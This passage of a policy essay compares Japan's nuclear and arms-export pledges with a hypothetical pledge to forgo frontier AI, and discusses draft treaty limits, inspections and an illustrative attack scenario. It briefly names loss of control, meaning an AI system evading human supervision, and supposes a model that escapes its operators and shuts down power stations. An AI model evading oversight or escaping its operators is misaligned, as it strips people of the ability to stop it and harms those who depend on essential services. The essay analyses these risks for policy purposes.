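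| Coalition partner | Komeito, opposed to a change | Ishin, in favour of one |
| Nuclear sharing | Rejected | Rejected |
| Okada answer | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| National Security Strategy | Pledge kept without an exception | Exception under consideration |

The two governments differed mainly over whether to put the Okada answer in writing, so this is the change that needs explaining.

The threat certainly grew. *Rethinking Japan's National Defense*, an article on the website Nippon.com, reports that since 2022 China's military budget has risen by 15.4 trillion yen and Japan's by 3.6 trillion. It also notes that in June 2025 a Chinese aircraft carrier sailed east of Iwo Jima for the first time. But the invasion of Ukraine was a greater shock than either of these, and the 2022 strategy still kept the pledge without an exception. The danger may have had to build up for a few years before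 it changed policy, and two cases are too few to rule that out.

Doubts about Washington also grew. Akiyama (2026) writes in *East Asia's Nuclear Drift* that Japan and South Korea gave up the idea of having their own nuclear weapons because they trusted American guarantees, and that this trust is now under strain. Stimson Center (2026) analysts cite Trump's tariffs and his sometimes cavalier attitude to alliances as reasons US partners are reconsidering how much to depend on Washington for arms. Montgomery and Yoshihara, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, believe Japan may be rethinking its aversion to building or hosting nuclear weapons.

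These doubts explain the exception less well than they seem to. Takaichi asked for looser wording in 2022, when Joe Biden was president, and her argument has hardly changed since. She wanted the American deterrent to work without hindrance, which suggests she still trusted it. Officials who did lose faith in Washington might want the exception to keep the Americans involved, but they might equally want Japan to build its own nuclear weapons, which the government has rejected.

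The change in leadership explains more of the weakening. Takaichi raised the same objection to the principles in 2022 and 2025, but by 2025 she was prime minister. According to a Kyodo report relayed by the Azerbaijani news site Haqqin, she urged colleagues in closed meetings in late 2025 to review the principles while avoiding the question in public.

But a willing leader is not enough. Abe kept the principles after the North Korean test in 2006 and called for a debate on nuclear sharing only after leaving office. Ishiba supported sharing for years but dropped it as prime minister. Both men governed with Komeito. Takaichi was the first prime minister since the invasion of Ukraine who could revise the strategy without Komeito's consent, and her new coalition partner was asking for a change.

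The loss of Komeito as a veto player therefore seems to be what turned Takaichi's view into a government proposal, with the growing threat as its public justification. The evidence is thin. To separate the leader's effect from the coalition partner's, we would need a prime minister like Kishida governing with Ishin, or one like Takaichi governing with Komeito. Ishiba comes closest to the second case, but he had also lost his majority. Kishida might have kept the pledge in 2022 even without pressure from Komeito. Komeito's departure also removed only one obstacle, since Takaichi still had to persuade her own party.

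### The arms-export limits, another pledge from 1967

Sato announced limits on arms exports in the same year as the non-nuclear principles. Like the non-introduction principle, they came from a prime minister's statement to the Diet rather than a statute. The government dropped them in 2014, after three decades of exceptions.

The original rule, of 21 April 1967, barred arms exports only to communist countries, countries under a UN arms embargo, and countries involved in a conflict or likely to be. Kubota (2008), in *Japan's New Strategy as an Arms Exporter*, explains that the government was responding to the Socialist Party, which objected to Japan's logistical support for American forces in Vietnam.

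In February 1976 Takeo Miki's government extended the limits on arms exports to cover the rest of the world. It used the verb *tsutsushimu*, roughly "to exercise restraint", which the defence scholar Sato (2015) identifies as the basis for restricting all arms transfers. Officials came to treat this as an almost complete ban. Because Miki had tightened the policy without passing a law, his successors could loosen it without one.

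The first important exception came in 1983, when the government allowed transfers of military technology to the United States so that the alliance could work effectively, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Japan's Policies on the Control of Arms Exports*. Other exceptions followed, many of them hard to object to. In 2006 Japan gave Indonesia patrol boats to fight piracy. The boats counted as arms because they had bulletproof plating. In December 2013 Japan supplied ammunition to South Korean peacekeepers in South Sudan who were running out.

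Abe's cabinet replaced the whole policy on 1 April 2014. In the new text, the Government of Japan said one reason was that it had repeatedly needed to make exceptions, because the 1976 policy ruled out exports to almost everywhere. Heigo Sato (2014) writes that governments of both main parties had aimed to dismantle the ban.

Under the 2014 rules, Japan could in practice export finished equipment only for rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping, unless it had developed the equipment with another country. In December 2023 the government also allowed exports of finished weapons made under a foreign licence to the country that owned the design, so that Japan could send Patriot missiles to the United States. In March 2024 it agreed to let other countries buy the fighter Japan is developing with Britain and Italy, with cabinet approval required for each sale.

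On 21 April 2026, exactly 59 years after Sato's statement, Takaichi's government abolished the five categories. Japan may now in principle export any finished equipment, including fighters and submarines. Lethal weapons can go only to countries that have signed a defence-transfer agreement with Japan, and 17 had then done so. The government normally excludes countries where fighting is under way, but it can make an exception in "special circumstances" if Japan's security requires it. Ministers must notify the Diet after approving a weapons export, but they don't need its consent.

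The government began narrowing the arms export ban in 1983, repealed it in 2014 and then loosened its replacement. The ban was so strict that it kept blocking reasonable exports. Each exception was easy to defend, but together they became an argument that the ban was outdated. Opposing every exception would have seemed unreasonable in 1983, although by 2026 it would have looked far-sighted.

The 2026 revision also helps separate the effect of Takaichi's leadership from that of Komeito's departure. The Government of Japan's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026) says that the parties began discussing the five categories after the 2022 strategy, but that "no conclusion was reached under the LDP-Komeito administration". The LDP and Ishin agreed on the change in their coalition deal and completed it within six months of taking office. Kishida had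 also wanted looser export rules, but he won Komeito's consent to fighter sales only by accepting tight conditions. Since he and Takaichi both favoured exports, the change of partner probably made the difference. This makes it more plausible that the change of partner also explains the emergency exception, although Takaichi pushed harder than Kishida on both.

### Why the nuclear limits may last longer

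The history of Japan's arms exports is a poor guide to its bans on possessing and producing nuclear weapons. No treaty required Japan to refuse all arms sales, and no international inspectors checked whether it did. A government that wanted nuclear weapons could not start with a small exception like the patrol boats for Indonesia, because even one bomb would violate the NPT.

The non-introduction principle is a much closer comparison. It also depends on government statements, and a sympathetic case, such as a damaged submarine, can lead to an exception. Even so, exceptions may accumulate more slowly, for two reasons.

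One is the money arms companies make from every relaxation of the export rules. Larger sales give them more reason to ask for the next one. The government plans to add policy provisions on expanding production capacity and on research aimed at exports, according to an Asahi report relayed by Xinhua. By contrast, no Japanese industry would earn much from admitting nuclear-armed ships to port, and the people who want to admit them are mostly politicians and defence specialists.

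The other is how often the question comes up. Foreign governments and Japanese companies regularly proposed deals that the export ban would have stopped, so ministers repeatedly had to choose between the ban and a particular sale. An emergency serious enough to meet Okada's conditions may never happen, so a written exception could stay in the strategy for decades without anyone using it or asking for another.

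This advantage would disappear if the United States put its new cruise missile on attack submarines, because each routine visit would raise the question again. The government would then face the same pressure that gradually weakened the export ban, and might find it easier to reinterpret "introduction" once than to approve repeated exceptions.

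## How long would a Japanese pledge to forgo frontier AI last under threat?

Japan has never promised to forgo frontier AI, and no government or international body seems to have asked it to. If Japan made such a promise by Diet resolution and cabinet statement, as it did with the non-introduction principle, it would probably start making exceptions within a year or two of a serious AI-enabled attack on another country. A promise not to train frontier models could last much longer if Japan had a treaty, inspections and guaranteed access to an ally's models. These are guesses based on Japan's nuclear and arms-export record, because there is no comparable AI pledge to study.

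The closest thing to a request came on 9 November 2026, when Takaichi joined an online session of a meeting on AI security in Paris. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers who sign it promise to publish what they know about their systems' abilities and risks, let qualified outsiders test them, and keep a way to shut them down. Governments promise to work on common tests and share warnings of serious incidents. None of these reported commitments would stop a country from building or using a frontier model.

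Japan still stayed out. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said the next day that the government was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that the United States had already resisted a related French plan for a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. Japan may have wanted to stay close to its ally, though Kihara gave no such reason.

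### What proposals for limiting AI would ask of Japan

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how companies deploy their models. Japan appears to fit this definition. Japan could not slow the leading developers by stopping its own work, so proposals for international limits focus on the United States and China.

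*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP) and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so nobody could train a frontier model within it.

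The draft would give Japan 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them into declared sites. Inspectors there could measure power use, install cameras and rerun declared work to check that the results match. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the draft's lower limit on training and two years to reach the upper one, so someone with a smaller cluster could not easily train anything the draft forbids. Japan would also have to ban some research into better AI methods.

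Some training runs would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The United States and China would also be the only initial members of the council that governs the agreement. Japan would therefore be giving China a veto over some Japanese AI research, which has no parallel in the NPT.

In return, Japan could keep running existing models and buying AI chips, which the draft denies to countries that stay out. It would also know that the United States and China had accepted the same limits. But it would not gain a right to use other countries' models, because the draft leaves that decision to their owners.

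Leaving such an agreement would be much harder than leaving the NPT. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, surrender or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. For Japan, this would include plants that the government has subsidised to revive the chip industry. If a country tried to build a frontier model after leaving, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

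A different plan might suit Japan better. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining national regulation with an international AI agency, an agreement on tracking AI chips, and a partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier AI together. Japan could hope to join that partnership, but it would then be helping to build frontier AI under shared control, which would resemble nuclear sharing more than the three non-nuclear principles.

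### Japan's present policy

Japanese policy is to build and use more AI. The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. The act's first article calls AI "a fundamental technology for the development of Japan's economy and society" in the official translation (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, 2025). The OECD's summary describes the law as encouraging research, use and voluntary action instead of imposing strict rules (*Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies*, 2026).

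The Act also provides for an AI Basic Plan and a strategy headquarters, which the prime minister chairs. In December 2025 Takaichi told the headquarters that "AI will dictate our national power" and promised to invest more than 1 trillion yen, as Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* reported.

Takaichi's cabinet approved a revised Basic Plan on 14 July 2026. According to Asia Today's *‘해킹하는 AI’ 등장 日 비상…금융·전력·통신 방어 강화*, which relays a Mainichi report, the plan treats high-performance AI as a key to national power and its misuse in cyberattacks as a major risk. The government would use advanced models to defend banks, power companies and telecommunications, and would support Japanese AI and chips. Four days earlier, Takaichi had said Japan needed the ability to develop and use AI also for security and cyber defence. In July 2024, the Defense Ministry published a basic policy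 on using AI, covering tasks such as identifying targets and analysing intelligence.

Takaichi takes the dangers seriously. In her November statement, which ASCII.jp reproduces, she listed loss of control alongside cyberattacks as a new security problem. Loss of control means that an AI system evades human supervision and people can't easily stop it. She also said Japan was reviewing the AI Promotion Act. The review could give developers new duties, but a promise to forgo frontier AI would contradict the Act's purpose.

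### Three promises Japan could make

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Japan could therefore make three separate promises that roughly match its nuclear principles.

| Promise | Nuclear counterpart | What it would forbid | A hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not owning | Not possessing | Japanese ministries, companies or universities holding the weights of a frontier model | A student downloads a model whose developer has published the weights |
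| Not training | Not producing | Training above a set limit in Japan, or by Japanese companies abroad | A company buys a foreign model and trains it further |
| Not hosting | Not permitting introduction | An ally's government or companies running frontier models on computers in Japan | An American base runs one on its own servers |

A Japanese bank that used a model hosted in Virginia would break none of these promises, much as Japan can rely on American submarines in the open ocean without breaking the non-introduction principle. Japan could also promise not to *use* frontier AI at all, but that would be like refusing the nuclear umbrella as well as the bomb, which no Japanese government has come close to doing.

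The promise not to host frontier AI would be hard to keep from the start. American cloud companies would have to keep their best models off the large data centres they already have in Japan. The United States would also have little reason to reveal which models its military was running at Yokosuka, so Japan could repeat the long dispute over the "introduction" of nuclear weapons.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

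Copying a warhead takes a factory and fissile material, while copying a model takes only a storage device. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Scher and colleagues do not propose to try, and their draft lets people use such models, limiting only how much further they can train them. A Japanese government could promise in good faith not to own frontier models without knowing how many copies were in the country.

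What counts as frontier AI also changes, whereas a bomb that would have broken Sato's pledge in 1967 would still break it today. Suppose Japan promises never to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years, a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need only 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²². That is close to the level below which their draft requires no approval. Japan could then train models as capable as those that worried people when it made the promise, without breaking the promise. This is why the draft restricts research as well as computation.

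Japan could instead define frontier AI by comparison with the best models of the day. The pledge would then permit a model in 2030 that it had ruled out in 2028, because the best models would have improved. Either definition lets the meaning of the pledge change without anyone editing the text.

The Atomic Energy Basic Act can limit Japan to peaceful uses of nuclear energy because a power station and a bomb are different objects, but the same frontier AI model can be used for both defence and attack. According to Asia Today, Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic released to a few organisations in April 2026, can find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers and write working code to attack them. A bank can use the same ability to repair its own systems before a criminal gets in. Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"* reported that Japan's three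 largest banks were trying to obtain access in May. A law that allowed only peaceful AI would not settle whether the banks could use the model.

### Which supports of nuclear restraint have an AI counterpart

American nuclear weapons can protect Japan for decades without being fired, but an AI model protects a power company only while it is running. An AI version of the nuclear umbrella would therefore have to give Japan regular access to the best American systems.

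Japan had no such guarantee in 2026. Its banks had to ask a private company for access to Mythos, and the draft treaty would leave the decision to grant access with the owner. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how governments could use controls built into AI chips to enforce agreements, comes closer to what Japan would need. It considers having countries with leading models share access to them, perhaps at a market price, under a rule or an expectation that states could verify.

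An access guarantee would be easier to test than the nuclear umbrella, because a power company in Osaka would know within minutes if it lost access. Years of reliable service could build trust, but one interruption during a crisis could destroy it. Japanese politicians would then have a much better argument for building a national model than they have ever had for building nuclear weapons.

The United States would also have less reason to hold Japan to an AI pledge than to its non-nuclear principles. It opposes a Japanese bomb but has no obvious reason to object to a Japanese frontier model, unless it has joined an agreement that forbids such models.

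AI also has no treaty like the NPT, with inspectors to check what states do. The Paris Call relies on its signatories to carry out their commitments. A future treaty could still give the promise not to train fairly good support. Scher and colleagues believe intelligence agencies could find data centres with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, because they need so much electricity and cooling, but that sites with fewer than 100 would be hard to find. Frontier training needs thousands of chips, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of catching it. They could not search every computer in Japan for copied weights, so the promise not to own would have to rest mostly on trust.

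When Sato made his political promise, Japanese law already limited the use of nuclear energy. A pledge to forgo frontier AI would instead be in tension with a law that directs the government to promote AI.

Public memory gives the nuclear principles much of their political force, and AI has nothing like Hiroshima. Japan used the city's name for the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched through the G7 in 2023 and which Takaichi still describes as a common basis for governing AI. The name invokes responsibility, but AI has no counterpart to the atomic bomb survivors who meet the prime minister every August. A future catastrophe might create such a group, but depending on what happened, its members might not support forgoing frontier AI. People who had lost their savings to a rival's AI might well want Japan to have a stronger one.

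Frontier AI also has no real counterpart to the veto players who stand in the way of a Japanese bomb. A company that wanted to train a large model would need chips, money and electricity, but under current law it could go ahead without political approval unless someone stopped it. A pledge would therefore depend on the government continually enforcing it against companies that wanted exemptions. The inaction that protects the ban on producing nuclear weapons would undermine a ban on training.

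Some business leaders do want limits on AI. Masayoshi Son, who heads the technology investor SoftBank and is one of AI's most prominent supporters, urged governments in October 2026 to regulate it together, according to Business Today's *Superintelligence could trun 'super dangerous' says SoftBank's Masayoshi Son*. But he was asking for safeguards that every country would share, and he would probably not support a Japanese pledge to forgo frontier AI while competitors kept developing it.

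### Would the pledge be weaker or stronger than the nuclear one?

A pledge to forgo frontier AI could be weaker than the non-nuclear principles because it could cost the economy more. Few Japanese people have lost a job or a sale because their country has no nuclear weapons. If frontier models make workers much more productive, a country that gives them up will fall further behind its competitors every year, and companies will tell the government so. The public would have no strong aversion to frontier AI to counter this pressure, and politicians could describe each exemption as help for hospitals or small businesses.

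Supporters would also find it hard to explain what the sacrifice achieved. By staying non-nuclear, Japan avoids giving South Korea and others a reason to build bombs, but a lone promise about AI would hardly affect the leading developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that even the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Japan is not in the lead, so it would gain no time. It could still hope to set an example or help start negotiations, but those hopes would sound unconvincing after an attack.

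However, Japan may find an AI pledge difficult to break. It already has tons of separated plutonium, but it would have to import most of the thousands of advanced chips needed for a frontier training run. It also could not stockpile chips for emergencies as it can plutonium, because they go out of date within a few years. And if Japan had assured access to American models, it would get most of the benefit of frontier AI without training its own. An official who proposed a national model would then have to explain why Japan should spend heavily on one that was worse than the American models it could already use.

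This argument holds for training, but it partly confuses inability with restraint. A country that cannot build something gives up little by promising not to build it, and the promise is not tested until the country can. Dependence on American AI also gives Japan a reason to develop its own. The July 2026 plan supports Japanese AI and chips even though American models are better, and a government that feared losing access would presumably spend more. Similarly, American allies have looked into building nuclear weapons when they thought American troops were leaving.

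An ally's promises may also become less dependable as AI improves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a reputation for keeping agreements is especially valuable if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trading with states without it, which is uncertain. The United States now has strong commercial reasons to treat Japan well. If American AI could replace much of what Japan sells, those reasons would weaken, and Japan would have given up its means of catching up.

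The evidence therefore suggests that some of the three promises would last longer than others. The promise not to train frontier models is the most likely to last, provided that Japan has dependable access to them and other countries accept the same limit. The promise not to own them would probably be broken quietly through copying, while the government kept repeating it. The promise not to host them looks weakest, because Japanese companies and American forces would both have everyday reasons to want the models nearby.

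### A scenario modelled on February 2022

Suppose that in 2028 Japan makes all three promises. The Diet passes a unanimous resolution, and the cabinet puts the promises in the National Security Strategy, but there is no treaty. The United States signs a short memorandum giving Japanese ministries and power companies access to leading American models over the internet.

In February 2030, during a dispute over a reef, China uses a frontier model to shut down ports, power stations and banks in the Philippines for five days. Manila asks an American developer for its best defensive system and gets it on the fourth day. That Sunday, a former Japanese prime minister says on television that Japan should discuss "AI sharing" without taboo. Under this arrangement, American models would run on computers in Japan, Japanese defence staff would operate them, and the American developer would keep the weights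 encrypted.

The prime minister rejects the idea the next morning, citing the Diet resolution. Most voters probably agree with her, though many also tell pollsters they would like a debate. So far, this closely resembles what happened in 2022.

The ruling party would have less reason to drop the idea of hosting an American AI model than it had to drop the idea of hosting American nuclear bombs in 2022. Its experts found then that bombs at a Japanese base would be an inviting target and add little to submarines at sea. A model hosted in Japan would be more useful, because it could keep running if an enemy cut the undersea cables to data centres abroad. Some experts would still object that the site would be a target, and the developer might fear that spies would steal the weights. Better security could address these objections, whereas it could not make a bomb vault hard to find.

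Within months, a minister might announce an exception, telling a Diet committee that if Japan cannot protect essential services in any other way, the government of the day will decide whether to let an ally install a frontier model temporarily. This would copy the Okada answer, but it would not stay unused for long, because hostile states and criminals attack Japanese networks all the time, whereas a nuclear-armed ship might never need to enter a Japanese port. Officials would also point out that they can't install a large model, connect it to the power grid and train staff during a five-day attack, so they would ask to install it beforehand and leave it switched off.

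By the end of 2030, Japan could be hosting an American model in peacetime under an exception meant for emergencies. Power companies would ask why they should pay for a system that sits idle. The government might let them use it for routine security checks, then for maintenance. Each step would seem reasonable, as the early exceptions to the arms-export ban did.

Revision would come last. In the next National Security Strategy, perhaps in 2032, the cabinet would keep all three promises but redefine "frontier" to mean only the few most capable models in the world. The installed system would no longer count, so Japanese engineers, who had been adapting it to local networks, would be free to train it further. The new definition would therefore also weaken the promise not to train.

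In this scenario, whose dates are only illustrative, Japan would go from rejection to an exception in under a year, and to reinterpretation in about two more years. With the nuclear principles, the government took from February 2022 to November 2026 to reach the point of considering merely writing down an existing exception. Change would probably come faster with AI because the need would arise so often and the advantages of hosting would be easier to demonstrate.

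The attack could instead strengthen support for the pledge. If the Chinese model had escaped its operators and shut down power stations in Shanghai too, many Japanese people might conclude that nobody should run such systems. The former prime minister would then struggle to present a local copy as protection.

A treaty would change the later stages more than the earlier ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues mainly limits training, so China could have carried out the attack with an existing model and might not have broken any rule. They warn that governments would also have to control the use of AI once someone had trained a system capable of catastrophic harm. Japan could withdraw by giving notice that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but it would lose its AI clusters and much of its chip industry just when it felt most threatened. It would more likely stay in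 and argue about what the limits meant, though American and Chinese inspectors could dispute its interpretation.

### Features that would help a pledge last

Japan could make the pledge more durable by promising only not to train frontier models. This would avoid a ban on copies, which could not be verified, and a ban on hosting, which Japan would be tempted to break every day. Critics would fairly say that Japan was objecting to the manufacture of dangerous systems while using them freely, much as people complain about its reliance on the nuclear umbrella. The narrower promise would still be better than three promises of which two were likely to fail.

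A statute would help because the cabinet could not rewrite it alone. It would have to state the training limit in numbers and require a Diet vote to raise it, since a ministry that could raise the limit itself might do so every year without attracting much notice. However, the Diet moves more slowly than AI develops, so legislators might leave the limit unchanged until it permitted dangerous models or blocked harmless ones. Blocking harmless models would give companies a good reason to demand repeal. A party as dominant as the LDP became in February 2026 could also repeal the law fairly easily.

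Inspection would let other countries see whether Japan was keeping its pledge, and would let a Japanese prime minister answer rumours of a secret programme. The choice of inspectors would probably draw objections. Many Diet members would refuse to admit Chinese officials to sites that also served the defence ministry. An international agency like the IAEA would be easier to accept, but Scher and colleagues want the two leading powers to check for themselves because neither would trust anyone else.

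Emergency terms would be most useful if the law defined them before an emergency. The law could require an actual attack on essential services, name the ministers who decide, and end the exception after 30 days unless the Diet extends it. Similarly, the draft treaty lets its technical director change some limits at once but requires the council's approval to keep a change beyond 30 days. Opponents would reply that any written exception invites governments to use it, as the Nagasaki survivor Takeshi Yamakawa said of the nuclear one. Defence officials would worry instead that an enemy could plan an attack to fall just short of the definition. A time limit addresses Yamakawa's objection better than the defence officials' worry, but it would not help much if officials had already connected the model to half the country's power stations and the Diet was afraid to switch it off.

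Some writers want controls that no government could remove alone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes proposals in which each member holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt their development by withholding it. This would make cheating very difficult, but it would also let China stop Japanese computers during a confrontation over Taiwan. A Japanese government that understood this would probably refuse to sign.

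The access guarantee seems likely to matter most, because without it Japan would have neither its own models nor anyone else's when facing an AI-armed rival. A short memorandum like the one in the scenario would be too weak. Japan would need a binding agreement that named the services it could use, gave it the same versions as American agencies, and set how quickly help must arrive in a crisis. The developers would also need to sign, since they run the models. The United States could still break the agreement if its own networks were under attack and computing power was short. Japan could reduce that risk by keeping an older model of its own, below the training limit, that could run essential services for a few weeks. Other countries might suspect that the model was the start of a national programme, so inspectors would need to be able to show them that it was not.
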